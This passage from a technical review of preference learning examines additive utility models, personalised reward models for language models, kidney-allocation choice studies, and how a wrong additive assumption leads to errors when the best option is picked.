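on the training data. The last term can store a separate value for each combination. It drops out for a new combination, which leaves f₁ + f₂. The model is therefore additive on new combinations whatever the truth is, but the two functions may have the wrong values because f₁₂ has absorbed part of the effect. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak.

In their main example, each component stands for a whole number from −4 to 4, and the target is the sum of the two. The training set contains only the pairs in which at least one number is 0. Let S be the share of the model's internal representation devoted to each component, which leaves 1 − 2S for the combination. Gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the data, and these divide each effect among the available terms in proportion to their shares. If every number appears with p different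 partners, its own term can serve all p pairs, whereas each combination term serves only one. The model therefore predicts the true sum multiplied by

m = pS / (pS + 1 − 2S)

When S = 0.4, m is 2/3 with one partner (p = 1) and 0.91 with five. Only a model with no combination term (S = ½) gets the sums exactly right. At the other extreme, a very deep random network represents almost only whole combinations, so it memorises the training data and hardly generalises.

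Shrinking the predictions for all new options by the same factor can misrank them against familiar ones. In the example with m = 2/3, the familiar pair (4, 0) keeps its correct value of 4. The new pair (3, 2) is worth 5, but the model predicts 3.3 and ranks it below the familiar pair. The shrinkage does little harm when people compare only new options with one another, because their order stays the same.

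Lippl and Stachenfeld tested the theory on networks that read pairs of handwritten digits or pairs of photographs. Predictions for new pairs were again too close to zero but still roughly proportional to the true sums. More training partners reduced the shrinkage, as the formula predicts. In one case with four partners, the range of the training values also mattered, which the theory doesn't explain. They did not test very large models such as language models, and they note that other ways of learning could avoid the problem.

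With three or more components, these models can also apply an interaction between two components to new combinations if that pair occurred in training. They may still learn the wrong rule. In one task, a context signal determined which of two features mattered. In the hardest version, the context alone predicted the right answer for two-thirds of the training examples. Many models used that shortcut, memorised the remaining third and failed on every new combination.

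Details of training can also affect whether a flexible network combines familiar parts correctly. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) trained image generators on four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smile, then asked for the other four. A generator that predicts continuous values succeeded, while one that predicts discrete codes produced badly distorted images. In related tests with simple shapes, leaving each factor out of the training descriptions 10% of the time was typically enough to make generators fail on new combinations.

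### Predicting interactions from single-feature data

Without additivity, the first three cells put no limit on the fourth. To predict it, a learner needs some other assumption in its place. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, a paper from August 2026, use assumptions about noise. Their method, DExtrI, learns from data in which only one feature at a time differs from zero, such as trials of single drugs, and predicts the outcomes of combinations. It models an outcome Y as

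Y = Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ g_k(β_k · x + h_k(ε))

where the first sum is an ordinary additive model and ε is normally distributed noise. Each g_k is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of features, so it can represent an interaction. The noise enters inside g_k and is not simply added to the outcome.

For example, let Y = exp(x₁ + x₂ + ε), where x₁ and x₂ are doses of 0 or 1 of two drugs and ε is standard normal noise. The median outcome is 1 with no drug and 2.7 with either drug alone, so the four-cell rule predicts 2.7 + 2.7 − 1 = 4.4 for both together. The correct median is 7.4, which can be found from the spread of outcomes without drugs. Those outcomes vary as exp(ε), so they cover the exponential curve far beyond 1. The median with one drug equals their 84th percentile, so one drug has the same effect as raising the noise by one standard deviation. Two drugs must then have the effect of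 two standard deviations, which moves the median to the 98th percentile, 7.4. If the noise were added after the exponential, the data would contain no information about the curve beyond 2.7.

The general theorem shows that single-feature data determine the distribution of outcomes for every combination within the observed ranges, given several assumptions. The combined interaction terms must always increase with the noise ε, which must be unbounded. Each interaction must involve at least two features, no two interactions may involve the same set, and the noise must enter different interactions in ways that grow at different rates. The functions g_k must belong to a particular family built from exponentials, which excludes polynomials, including the square of a weighted sum. The neural networks that implement DExtrI do not enforce all of these conditions, so DExtrI's performance has to be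 judged by experiment.

Those experiments gave mixed results. Šola and colleagues trained on 11,856 single-drug measurements from a cancer-drug screen and tested on 358,560 measurements of drug pairs. DExtrI had a mean squared error of 1.05, compared with 1.68 for an additive neural network and 2.52 for an unrestricted one. On a larger screen, ALMANAC, the additive network did best, with an error of 0.73 compared with 0.82 for DExtrI. In the third test, the task was to predict the error rates of machine-learning models from 39 trials that changed one setting at a time. DExtrI's error was 3% to 27% lower than the additive network's on seven of eight tasks, and higher on the eighth.

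The method is hard to apply to comparison queries because it matches many percentiles of a measured outcome. A choice between two patients has only two possible answers, so repeating the question gives an estimate of only one probability.

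## Measured savings in human and language-model data

The largest measured saving is a 25-fold reduction in the comparisons needed from a new language-model user. It comes mostly from features learned on other people's answers rather than from additivity. The kidney data are a better test of additivity because their features are fixed in advance. On those data, simple models are usually a few percentage points more accurate than flexible ones.

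### Predicting kidney-allocation choices

Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant in both of the kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues. Study One, the running example, had 15 participants with about 383 usable answers each. Study Two had 40 participants with about 330 answers each. Patients in Study Two had five features: elderly dependents, life years gained, years on the waiting list, weekly work hours after the transplant, and obesity. Obesity had five levels and the other features had three each, which makes 405 possible patients. For these features, a linear model has 5 parameters, an additive model has 12 and an unrestricted model has 404.

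For each person, the researchers trained every model on a random 70% of the answers and tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this 20 times. That gives about 268 training answers in Study One and 231 in Study Two. They also created five simulated decision-makers with 1,000 answers each. The table shows average accuracy:

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
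| Additive, with splines | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| The researchers' monotone model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Bradley–Terry with a neural-network utility | 90% | 78% | 77% |

The monotone model has one function per feature, and each function can only rise or only fall. It is strictly additive for the simulated participants but not for the real ones, where one feature, chosen by cross-validation, can change the functions of the others.

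The neural network was only one point behind the linear model in Study One and three points behind in Study Two, which are small gaps given how much the models differ in size. The network had about 210 parameters in the first study and 230 in the second, almost as many as there were training answers.

Accuracy is not very sensitive to errors in the estimated utilities, because those errors mostly affect predictions for near ties, where even the right prediction is little better than chance. If a person answers consistently enough that most pairs are clear, estimating m parameters from n answers lowers accuracy by roughly m/(4n). With 268 answers, the loss is 0.4 percentage points for a linear model of the 81 patients, 0.7 for an additive model and 7.5 for an unrestricted one. A tenfold difference in the number of comparisons needed would therefore appear in this table as a gap of about seven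 points.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the flexible models either. The logistic regression used differences between the two patients' features, so swapping the patients automatically reverses its prediction. The ordinary neural network and the random forest had to learn that symmetry from the data. The Bradley–Terry model in the last row of the table doesn't have this disadvantage, because it is symmetric whatever its utility function. It tied with the linear model in Study One but was 11 points behind in Study Two. The ordinary network is even less constrained and still reached 86%, so flexibility can't explain the whole gap, and poor training probably contributed.

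Cousins and colleagues also trained the models on between 10 and 100 answers, which is a more direct test of sample efficiency. Their monotone model needed fewer answers than the others to reach high accuracy, most clearly for the simulated decision-makers. They don't report how many comparisons this saved.

Modelling an interaction made little difference to accuracy, even for the participant who seemed to value life gained only when a patient had no dependents. The model that allowed this interaction scored 78% and the linear model 76%, a difference of two or three answers out of about 115 in each test split.

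### Why the splines lost to straight lines

A spline is a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces. Every straight line is also a spline, so with unlimited data the spline model could not have done worse than the linear one. With a few hundred answers, it can do worse, because any flexibility it doesn't need makes it more likely to fit noise.

By the m/(4n) rule, an additive model should score about 0.4 points below a linear one in Study One and 0.8 points below in Study Two if all the true functions are straight. The expected gaps rise to 1.2 and 2.2 points if the spline model fits separate functions for the left-hand and right-hand patients, which doubles its parameters and adds a constant. Cousins and colleagues don't specify which version they used. The actual gaps were three and five points, so extra parameters account for less than half of the loss.

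The rest may come from a few participants whose choices the model fitted very badly. The standard deviation of the spline model's accuracy was 9 points in Study One and 11 in Study Two, compared with 6 and 5 for the linear model. A fit can go wrong in this way when someone almost never chooses patients with a particular level of a feature, because the best-fitting value for that level then tends towards minus infinity unless a penalty limits it. The monotone model also has a separate function for each feature and did at least as well as the linear model in both studies, so separate functions alone are not the problem.

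For the simulated decision-makers, the order reversed in the spline model's favour for two reasons. First, their rules came from interviews about how people choose, and several involved thresholds. One rule gave a patient one point for having any dependents, however many, and another point for having waited more than six years. A straight line cannot represent such a jump, but a spline can approximate it. Second, the models had 700 training answers rather than 268, which reduced the estimation error from each extra parameter by more than half.

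One simulated decision-maker had no utility function at all. It counted the features on which each patient was better and picked the patient with the higher count. Suppose higher is better on three features and the patients are otherwise identical:

| Patient | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

B beats A on two features, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two. No assignment of utilities can reproduce this cycle. The simulated decision-maker with these cyclic preferences was the only one for whom the monotone model did not beat both the linear model and the neural network.

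### Reward factorization

Replies from a language model don't come with a short list of features, so a learner has to find some and also handle disagreement between users. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one. A single reward model trained on both users gives the two replies nearly equal scores, which satisfies neither user.

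Shenfeld and colleagues give each user a separate weighted sum of shared "base functions":

r(y) = w₁φ₁(y) + w₂φ₂(y) + … + w_J φ_J(y)

Here y is a reply together with its prompt. The functions φ₁ to φ_J are the same for everyone, and only the J weights are personal. Training has three steps:

1. Put the answers in a table with one row per user and one column per pair of replies. Approximate this table with J numbers for each user and J for each pair, using a standard method called singular value decomposition.
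2. Train a neural network to produce each pair's J numbers from the text.
3. Adjust the network and the users' weights together to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

The penalty is needed because doubling every base function and halving every weight leaves all rewards unchanged. Results varied much more between training runs when the researchers used random starting values instead of the approximation in step 1.

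For a new user, the network stays fixed and the learner fits only the J weights, using penalised logistic regression. More base functions can describe users better, but each one adds a weight to estimate. In a test with 40 answers per new user, using more than six functions brought little further improvement.

The main experiment used 84 simulated users. Each was a language model told to prefer replies with two traits, such as being concise and formal, and each judged the same 100 pairs. With eight base functions, the method needed about one twenty-fifth as much data as training a separate model for each user. The separate models needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. Using active learning to choose the pairs, as described earlier, also helped.

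The weighted sum alone probably does not explain the 25-fold saving, because the separate models had much the same form when data were scarce. With 5 to 40 answers, they worked best when the researchers froze the network and trained only its last layer, which is also a weighted sum of features. Those features came from general language training, whereas the eight base functions came from other users' preferences.

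Those other users also had to supply roughly 5,400 answers for the training set. If each new user answers 20 questions instead of 500, the number of answers saved matches that total after about 11 new users.

Each base function is a neural network that reads the whole reply, so it doesn't have to be additive in the reply's ordinary features. It can capture an interaction, as the extra feature "decades gained if there are no dependents" did in the kidney example. Good results from reward factorization therefore don't show that people's preferences are additive feature by feature.

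Shenfeld and colleagues also tried the method on 28 volunteers, mostly science and engineering researchers at Harvard and MIT. (An appendix plots results for only 25.) Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of replies. The program learned their weights from the first 15, using base functions from the simulated users. In the other 15, they chose between a GPT-4o reply and a personalised revision of it. The volunteers preferred the personalised reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). That interval is about twice as wide as it would be if all 420 test answers were independent, because some volunteers preferred the personalised reply almost every time while others were close to indifferent.

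The program made each personalised reply by generating many revisions and picking the one that best fitted the user's weights. The study had no comparison group that received revisions picked with average weights, so part of the 67% may reflect users preferring revised replies in general.

### Separating the weighted sum from the features

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, independently proposed nearly the same model and ran the control that this question needs. Their simulated users judged replies by 13 measurable properties, such as length and the number of adverbs. Each user either liked or disliked each property, with equal strength, and answered without noise. These preferences are exactly additive, but the model had to discover suitable features from the text. The researchers trained it on answers from 60 simulated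 raters and tested it on 500 new users, each of whom supplied ten answers:

| Model | Accuracy for new users |
|---|---|
| One shared reward model, no personal weights | 62.6% |
| Personal weights on the shared model's 1,024 features | 62.9% |
| Personal weights on 32 features learned with rater identities | 70.5% |

The last two models are both weighted sums, but only one improved on the shared model. The features of the one that improved were learned from data that identified which rater gave each answer. The shared model was trained without that information, so nothing in its training favoured keeping features on which raters disagree.

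The control isn't perfect, since one model had to estimate 1,024 weights from ten answers and the other had to estimate only 32. Some of the eight-point gain may come from having fewer features rather than better ones. In either case, the learner found those features using about 192,000 answers from other people.

A new user still has to answer enough questions for personal weights to be worthwhile:

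| Answers from the new user | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.8% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 79.0% |

With five answers or fewer, the personalised model did worse than the shared one, which needs no answers from the new user at all.

Barreto and colleagues also analyse how to collect the shared data. Suppose K raters give n answers each. For any fixed model, their bound on the difference between its average loss on the training data and its true average loss is, for large K, proportional to

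√((W/n + B)/K)

where W measures how much the loss varies within one rater's answers and B how much it varies between raters. More answers per rater reduce only the W term, so a limited budget should go to as many raters as possible. If W and B are equal, 600 raters with 10 answers each give a bound about a third as large as 60 raters with 100 answers each, although the total number of answers is the same.

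A further test used publicly available reward models as users, so the preferences were not designed to be additive. Each reward model served in turn as the new user and supplied 50 answers. The personalised model matched or beat both alternatives in most cases. However, the researchers had kept only pairs on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority, which favours personalisation.

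### Smaller gains with real annotators

So far, most of the language-model users have been simulated. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, tested similar models on two datasets from real people. The first, PRISM, contains conversations between language models and people from many countries. Cai, Li and colleagues used 1,287 of its participants, who averaged six conversations each. In the second, 40 annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. In both datasets, half of the people were new users whose data was not used in training.

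| Model | New PRISM users | New Reddit annotators |
|---|---|---|
| One shared Bradley–Terry model | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| LoRe, a version of reward factorization | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Cai and colleagues' method | 64.9% | 69.0% |

The largest gain from personalisation here is 1.2 points, compared with eight points in the simulation by Barreto and colleagues. LoRe did worse than the shared model on PRISM, where each person supplied very little data. The annotators may differ less than simulated users do, or their answers may be too noisy to reveal the differences.

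The method of Cai and colleagues also uses a weighted sum of base functions, but it learns shared starting weights for new users. During training, it updates these weights by one step using a few of a person's answers, then tests how well the updated weights predict that person's other answers. It adjusts the starting weights and the base functions to improve this prediction, with more emphasis on people whose answers remain hard to predict.

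The researchers tested parts of the method by removing or replacing them one at a time. Without the learned starting point, which again comes from other people's data, accuracy for new PRISM users fell by 1.8 points, from 64.9% to 63.1%. Replacing the weighted sum with a single adaptable network lowered it by 1.1 points, from 64.9% to 63.8%. The method used only two base functions, and adding more made no noticeable difference.

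*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger gain, but the saving may depend little on adding up features. The model describes each user as a mixture of a few typical users. It was tested on a version of the Reddit data in which one group always prefers the longer summary and the other the shorter. With ten answers from each new user, it reached 91.6% accuracy, while an earlier personalised method reached about 55%. But with two typical users and mixture weights that sum to one, the model has only one number to estimate for each person. Length is also the only feature that matters, so there are no other features to add. On real PRISM users, Cai and colleagues measured only 61.4% accuracy for the same framework, which is below the shared model.

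Flexible adaptation methods can also reduce accuracy when a user has given few answers. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax (2026)* tested adaptation to five simulated users, with 50 examples from each. Two models that combine several specialised networks became less accurate after adapting. A simpler ensemble with fixed weights outperformed both, but a third model of this kind, which uses only a few of its networks at a time, did best. The test left little room for improvement, since a single reward model already averaged 92.4%.

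### New people, but not new combinations

None of these experiments deliberately held out combinations of features. Barreto and colleagues tested new users on new prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues did too, and their test users also had pairs of traits that no training user had. But the new users answered questions themselves, and the learner estimated their weights from those answers. The experiments therefore didn't test whether a learner could predict the preferences of someone who likes concise, formal replies solely from the answers of people who liked only one of those traits.

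The random splits in the kidney study happen to test unseen combinations to some extent. In Study One, each patient appears in the training data six or seven times on average, so almost every test pair consists of two patients seen in training. In Study Two, which has only 231 training pairs for 405 patients, about a third of the patients never appear in training, and more than half of the test pairs include at least one of them. The linear and monotone models still predicted 89% and 90% of answers.

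This is an easy version of the problem, though, because the gaps are scattered at random. Any two levels of different features still appear together 30 to 50 times on average in the training data, so an additive model never has to predict the effect of two levels that did not appear together in training. Cousins and colleagues also don't report accuracy separately for pairs with an unseen patient.

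A proper test of generalisation would remove every training pair that includes a particular combination, such as a very obese patient with four years on the waiting list, and then measure accuracy on those pairs. Cousins and colleagues include the participants' answers with their paper, so this would require no new participants.

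## How a wrong additive assumption produces error

If a person's preferences include interactions, an additive model stays wrong however many comparisons it learns from. The size and direction of the error depend on which pairs the person compared. The error tends to matter most when someone uses the model to pick the best option.

### Estimation error and approximation error

A fitted model can be wrong because it had only a limited number of noisy answers, which is estimation error, or because no model in its class matches the truth, which is approximation error. More data reduces only estimation error. Luo and colleagues prove that, for comparisons, a fitted reward model's expected log-likelihood falls below that of the true reward by at most the sum of one term for each kind of error. They point out that earlier theory largely neglected the approximation term. Some recent theoretical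 papers still set it to zero. For example, Ben Yahmed and colleagues assume that the learner's class contains the true reward function.

Let Δ² be the mean squared error in utility differences that remains when the best additive model has unlimited data. Suppose we measure errors in units where each estimated parameter adds 1/n after n comparisons. An additive model with d parameters then has a total error of about d/n + Δ², and an unrestricted model with D parameters has an error of about D/n. The additive model is more accurate as long as

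n < (D − d)/Δ²

For the 81 patients, d is 8 and D is 80, so the crossover is at 7,200 comparisons if Δ² is 0.01 and at 720 if Δ² is 0.1.

| Comparisons | Additive, Δ² = 0.01 | Additive, Δ² = 0.1 | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 383 | 0.031 | 0.121 | 0.209 |
| 720 | 0.021 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 7,200 | 0.011 | 0.101 | 0.011 |
| 72,000 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.001 |

We can convert these units into utilities because, with Bradley–Terry answers, each parameter adds about 5/n to the mean squared error in utility differences. A Δ² of 0.01 therefore corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2 in a utility difference, and a Δ² of 0.1 corresponds to about 0.7. For comparison, the typical utility difference between two patients is 1.2.

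Suppose that life gained stops mattering once a patient has any dependents, much as it seemed to for one participant in the kidney study. With the invented numbers, the best additive model then has a mean squared error of 0.11 in utility differences, or an error of about 0.3 for a typical pair. The unrestricted model becomes the better choice at roughly 3,000 comparisons, about eight times the 383 that Cousins and colleagues had from each participant. With 383 comparisons, it would be the better choice only if interactions distorted a typical utility difference by about 1.0 or more.

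This calculation is a heuristic. Its large-sample formula for the estimation error changes somewhat when the model is wrong. It assumes that the model will be used on the same mix of pairs it was trained on. It compares only two extremes, although a model with a few interaction terms, or with a penalty on large ones, may do better than both. It measures the average error over pairs, which can be small even when the model is badly wrong about one important option.

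### Two additions that clash

Suppose someone likes milk in tea and likes lemon in tea, but dislikes the two together because lemon curdles milk. An additive model has one weight for milk and one for lemon. The table shows the true utilities and what two additive models make of them:

| Tea | True utility | Trained without the last tea | Fitted to all pairs equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
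| Milk | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Lemon | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Milk and lemon | −1 | 2 | −1 |

The first model learned from comparisons among plain tea, tea with milk and tea with lemon. With a weight of 1 each for milk and lemon, it has zero approximation error on these training pairs. For tea with both, it predicts a utility of 1 + 1 = 2 and an 88% chance that the person chooses it over plain tea, but the true chance is 27%. The model ranks tea with both first of the four, although it is the worst. More answers about the other three teas would only make the wrong prediction more precise. The data pass the earlier test for predicting unseen combinations, but that test assumes additivity.

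The second model does see the tea with both. We can fit it by least squares to the true utility differences of all six pairs, with equal weight on each. Milk and lemon play the same role, so they get the same weight w, and the sum of squared errors is

2(w − 1)² + (2w + 1)² + 2(w + 2)²

The first term comes from comparing tea with a single addition to plain tea, the second from comparing tea with both additions to plain tea, and the third from comparing tea with both to tea with just one. Comparing milk with lemon adds nothing to the sum, because the model correctly treats them as tied. The sum is smallest at w = −0.5. At that value, the model is right about tea with both, but it ranks plain tea above the two teas the person likes best.

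No additive model can rank all four teas correctly. By the four-cell rule, the utilities of tea with milk and tea with lemon must add up to the same total as those of plain tea and tea with both. So the first two teas can't both rank above the other two.

### Fitted weights depend on the pairs

The same person, with the same preferences, produced weights of +1 in one dataset and −0.5 in the other. To see how the weight moves between these values, let s be the share of comparisons that include the tea with both additions, spread equally over its three possible opponents. The remaining comparisons are between plain tea and one addition, with milk and lemon equally common. The least-squares weight is then

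w = (1 − 3s)/(1 + s)

| Share of comparisons with the clashing tea | Weight on each addition | Tea ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | Milk and lemon |
| 10% | 0.64 | Milk and lemon |
| 33% | 0 | All tied |
| 60% | −0.50 | Plain |
| 100% | −1.00 | Plain |

The 60% row shows the equal-weight fit from before, since three of the five pairs that affect the weight include the clashing tea. The model doesn't rank either of the two best teas alone in first place at any share.

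Statisticians know this effect from ordinary regression. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, show that when the true relationship is not linear, the best-fitting slopes depend on where the data fall. They trace the formal study of wrong models to the 1960s and especially to the econometrician Halbert White. A sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), extends the result to any type of regression. If the model is right, its parameters do not depend on which inputs appear in the data.

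Buja and colleagues also note that if the inputs are a random sample, the slopes of a wrong model vary from sample to sample even when the measurements contain no noise. The usual standard errors don't account for this variation. In a regression on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, robust standard errors for the individual factors ranged from 0.58 to 1.84 times the usual ones. Two preference studies of the same person could therefore report different weights, with confidence intervals that don't overlap, just because they drew different pairs.

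### What maximum likelihood converges to

Preference learners usually maximise likelihood instead of minimising squared errors, but the result still depends on the pairs. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, fitting a Bradley–Terry model minimises

average over compared pairs of KL(true choice probability ‖ model's choice probability)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Each pair counts in proportion to how often people compared it. Maximum likelihood therefore finds the closest model in the class, but "closest" refers to the pairs in the data.

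For the six tea pairs in equal numbers, maximum likelihood gives each addition a weight of −0.39, compared with −0.5 for least squares, and the ranking is the same. In the table of shares, the weight changes sign at 36% with maximum likelihood and at 33% with least squares. The two methods agree closely because, when all choice probabilities are near one half, the Bradley–Terry fit is almost exactly a least-squares fit to the log-odds, with each pair weighted by its frequency (Xing, 2026, *Attention Limited Reward Learning*).

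Xing's own example has a different kind of misspecification, in which people pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. Options A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but people notice the difference between B and C far more easily than the other two. The log-odds of choosing the better option are ε for A against B, ε for A against C, and 5ε for B against C, for some small ε. If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted utilities are 8ε/3 for A, 10ε/3 for B and 0 for C. The model ranks B above A, even though most people choose correctly in every pair. The model has a free utility for each option, so the problem is not limited to additive models.

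*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) finds a similar reversal in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the paper's example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The language model has a single adjustable parameter, which can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. Since people prefer the first, training makes it more likely and the second, which is the best of the three, less likely. The average reward ends up lower than before training, even though the data are unlimited and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

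A poor fit may be hard to spot in the training loss. A wrong additive assumption raises the log loss per answer by at most one-eighth of the model's mean squared error in utility differences. In the example where life gained counts only for patients without dependents, the increase is at most 0.014, while random guessing has a log loss of 0.69 per answer.

### Aliasing

An interaction between two features can also distort the estimated effect of a third feature that isn't part of the interaction, when the third tends to appear with a particular combination of the first two.

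Suppose the tea drinker doesn't care about sugar, but a study happens to use these four teas:

| Tea in the study | True utility |
|---|---|
| Sugar only | 0 |
| Milk only | 1 |
| Lemon only | 1 |
| Milk, lemon and sugar | −1 |

The two teas with sugar have an average utility of −0.5 and the two without average 1, so the estimated effect of sugar is −1.5. The estimated effects of milk and lemon are −0.5 each. These three effects, together with a constant, reproduce all four utilities exactly. Nothing in the data shows that the person dislikes milk and lemon together and is indifferent to sugar.

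Designers of experiments call this aliasing or confounding. It comes from testing only some of the possible combinations. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a handbook page from the US standards agency, describes a three-factor design in which the settings of the third factor are the product of the settings of the first two. The third factor's effect then can't be estimated separately from the interaction between the other two. The four teas form such a design.

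The nine-patient array from earlier has the same weakness. Suppose again that life gained counts for nothing once a patient has dependents, while the true effects of four drinks a day and two crimes, the highest levels, remain −1.0 and −0.6. The standard calculation from the nine utilities gives −0.6 and −0.2 instead. A reader of these results would conclude that the person hardly cares about criminal records.

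If the study instead covers all 81 patients equally, a least-squares fit gets the effects of drinking and crimes exactly right, and the interaction distorts only the estimated effects of the two features involved. For example, three decades of life gained get a value of 0.4, the average of 1.2 for patients with no dependents and 0 for each of the other two groups.

### From a small error everywhere to a large error in the choice

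Even if the best additive model is within ε of the true value of every option, the option a learner picks may not be within about ε of the best option, because the learner has to estimate that model from options whose values each depart from it a little.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, study this problem for a learner that chooses options and observes their numerical rewards. They assume that each reward is within ε of a linear function of d features. By measuring about 4d log log d + 16 well-chosen options, the learner can find one whose reward is within roughly

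2ε(1 + √(2d))

of the best. With eight parameters, as in the additive model of the patients, this is 10ε. A model that is accurate to within 0.1 for every patient could therefore lead to a choice that is worse than the best by as much as 1.0.

The proof has four steps:

1. Choose which options to measure, and how much weight to put on each, so that a least-squares fit gives stable predictions for every option. A 1960 theorem by Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz guarantees that such a design exists.
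2. Write the prediction for any option as a weighted sum of the measured rewards. The linear part of the rewards comes out exactly right, so the prediction misses the linear function by the same weighted sum of the measured options' departures from it.
3. Each departure is at most ε, so this sum is at most ε times the total size of the weights, ignoring their signs. The design keeps that total below √(2d).
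4. Add the new option's own departure, which is at most ε. The learner may overrate the option it picks by this amount and underrate the best option by the same amount, which doubles the possible loss.

In the nine-patient array, much of the random noise cancels, but departures from additivity may not. The predicted utility of the best possible patient is a sum of six measured utilities, with one multiplied by ⅔, three by ⅓ and two by −⅓. If each departure has size ε and they all push the prediction in the same direction, the prediction is off by 7ε/3, not counting the new patient's own departure from additivity.

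Lattimore and colleagues also show that, for some sets of features, a learner can't do much better without an enormous number of measurements. They build on work by Simon Du and colleagues and consider many options whose feature lists are almost unrelated to one another. One option has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. A linear function can match these rewards to within ε by giving 1 to the option with reward 1 and nearly 0 to the others. But measuring any of the others returns 0 and doesn't show which remaining option has the reward, so the learner has to check about half of all the options on average.

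With 1,000 features, getting within 2ε of the best option can take more than 10 trillion measurements, but fewer than 8,000 are enough to get within about 91ε. With eight features, this lower bound is only about one measurement, so it doesn't meaningfully limit learning about the 81 patients.

*Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) finds the same √d factor, with a matching lower bound, for a learner that must earn rewards while it learns. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (Dong and Yang, 2023) shows that a learner can avoid the factor if only s of the d weights are nonzero. The number of measurements then grows like (d/ε)^s, which is manageable only when s is small.

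The factor of √d applies to the error on the worst option but not to the average error. When the test options come from the same source as the training options, Lattimore and colleagues give a mean squared error of order d/n + ε², the same form as in the crossover calculation above.

### The same result for comparisons

These theorems assume that the learner observes numerical rewards. Much of the theory for learning from comparisons assumes that the model is correct, but both parts of the argument extend fairly directly to comparisons.

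If every utility is within ε of an additive model, every utility difference is within 2ε. A learner can repeat each question in a suitable design until its estimates of the log-odds are accurate, and then fit the weights by least squares. The same four steps bound the error in every predicted difference by 2ε(1 + √(2d)). Picking the best option relies on only one such difference, the one between the chosen option and the true best, so the final bound is the same as before. However, this method needs many more answers, especially for pairs in which people almost always choose the same option. The argument doesn't cover maximum likelihood, which weights the errors differently.

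The lower bound for reward measurements also applies to comparisons, because anyone who knows the rewards of two options can simulate a person's choice between them. A method that needed few comparisons could therefore be turned into one that needed at most twice as many reward measurements. Lattimore and colleagues prove that no method can succeed with so few measurements for the hardest sets of features.

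For comparisons, the earlier bound by Luo and colleagues limits the reward lost by picking the top-scoring reply, whatever the source of the model's error. Without further assumptions, this loss is at most proportional to the cube root of the mean squared error in rewards, so cutting the squared error by a factor of 1,000 reduces the bound only tenfold. If people clearly prefer the best reply for almost every prompt, the bound becomes nearly proportional to the squared error.

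*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) considers language models trained with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. If the reward model can't represent the true reward, the resulting language model can be worse than the best available one. DPO avoids this loss if the language model can represent the ideal behaviour, because DPO doesn't use a separate reward model.

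### Why optimisation favours overrated combinations

An option can score highly because its utility is high or because the model makes a large error in its favour, so picking the highest-scoring option selects for both. The model's errors therefore do more harm than they would if the top-ranked option were typical.

Write u for the true utility and û for the model's estimate. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so û(chosen) ≥ û(best), where "best" means the option with the highest true utility. Rearranging gives

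[û(chosen) − u(chosen)] − [û(best) − u(best)] ≥ u(best) − u(chosen)

The left side is how much more the model overrates the chosen option than the best one, and the right side is the utility lost by that choice. The model therefore loses utility only if it overrates its choice, relative to the best option, by at least the amount lost. In the tea example, the model trained without the clashing tea overrates that tea by 3 and rates tea with milk correctly. Choosing the clashing tea loses 2.

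The risk of error grows with the number of features that can be combined. Suppose a pizza can have up to ten toppings. Each topping adds 1 to utility, but every pair subtracts 0.25 because the flavours clash. A learner that compares a plain pizza only with one-topping pizzas gives every topping a weight of 1.

| Toppings | Predicted utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
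| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | −1.25 |

The model looks nearly right on pizzas with one or two toppings. It predicts that people choose two toppings over one 73% of the time, and the true figure is 68%. But it predicts the highest utility for the pizza with all ten toppings, which people like less than a plain one. The interaction between two toppings lowers utility by 0.25, which is too little to notice in a single pair. The ten-topping pizza has 45 pairs, so the interactions lower its utility by 11.25.

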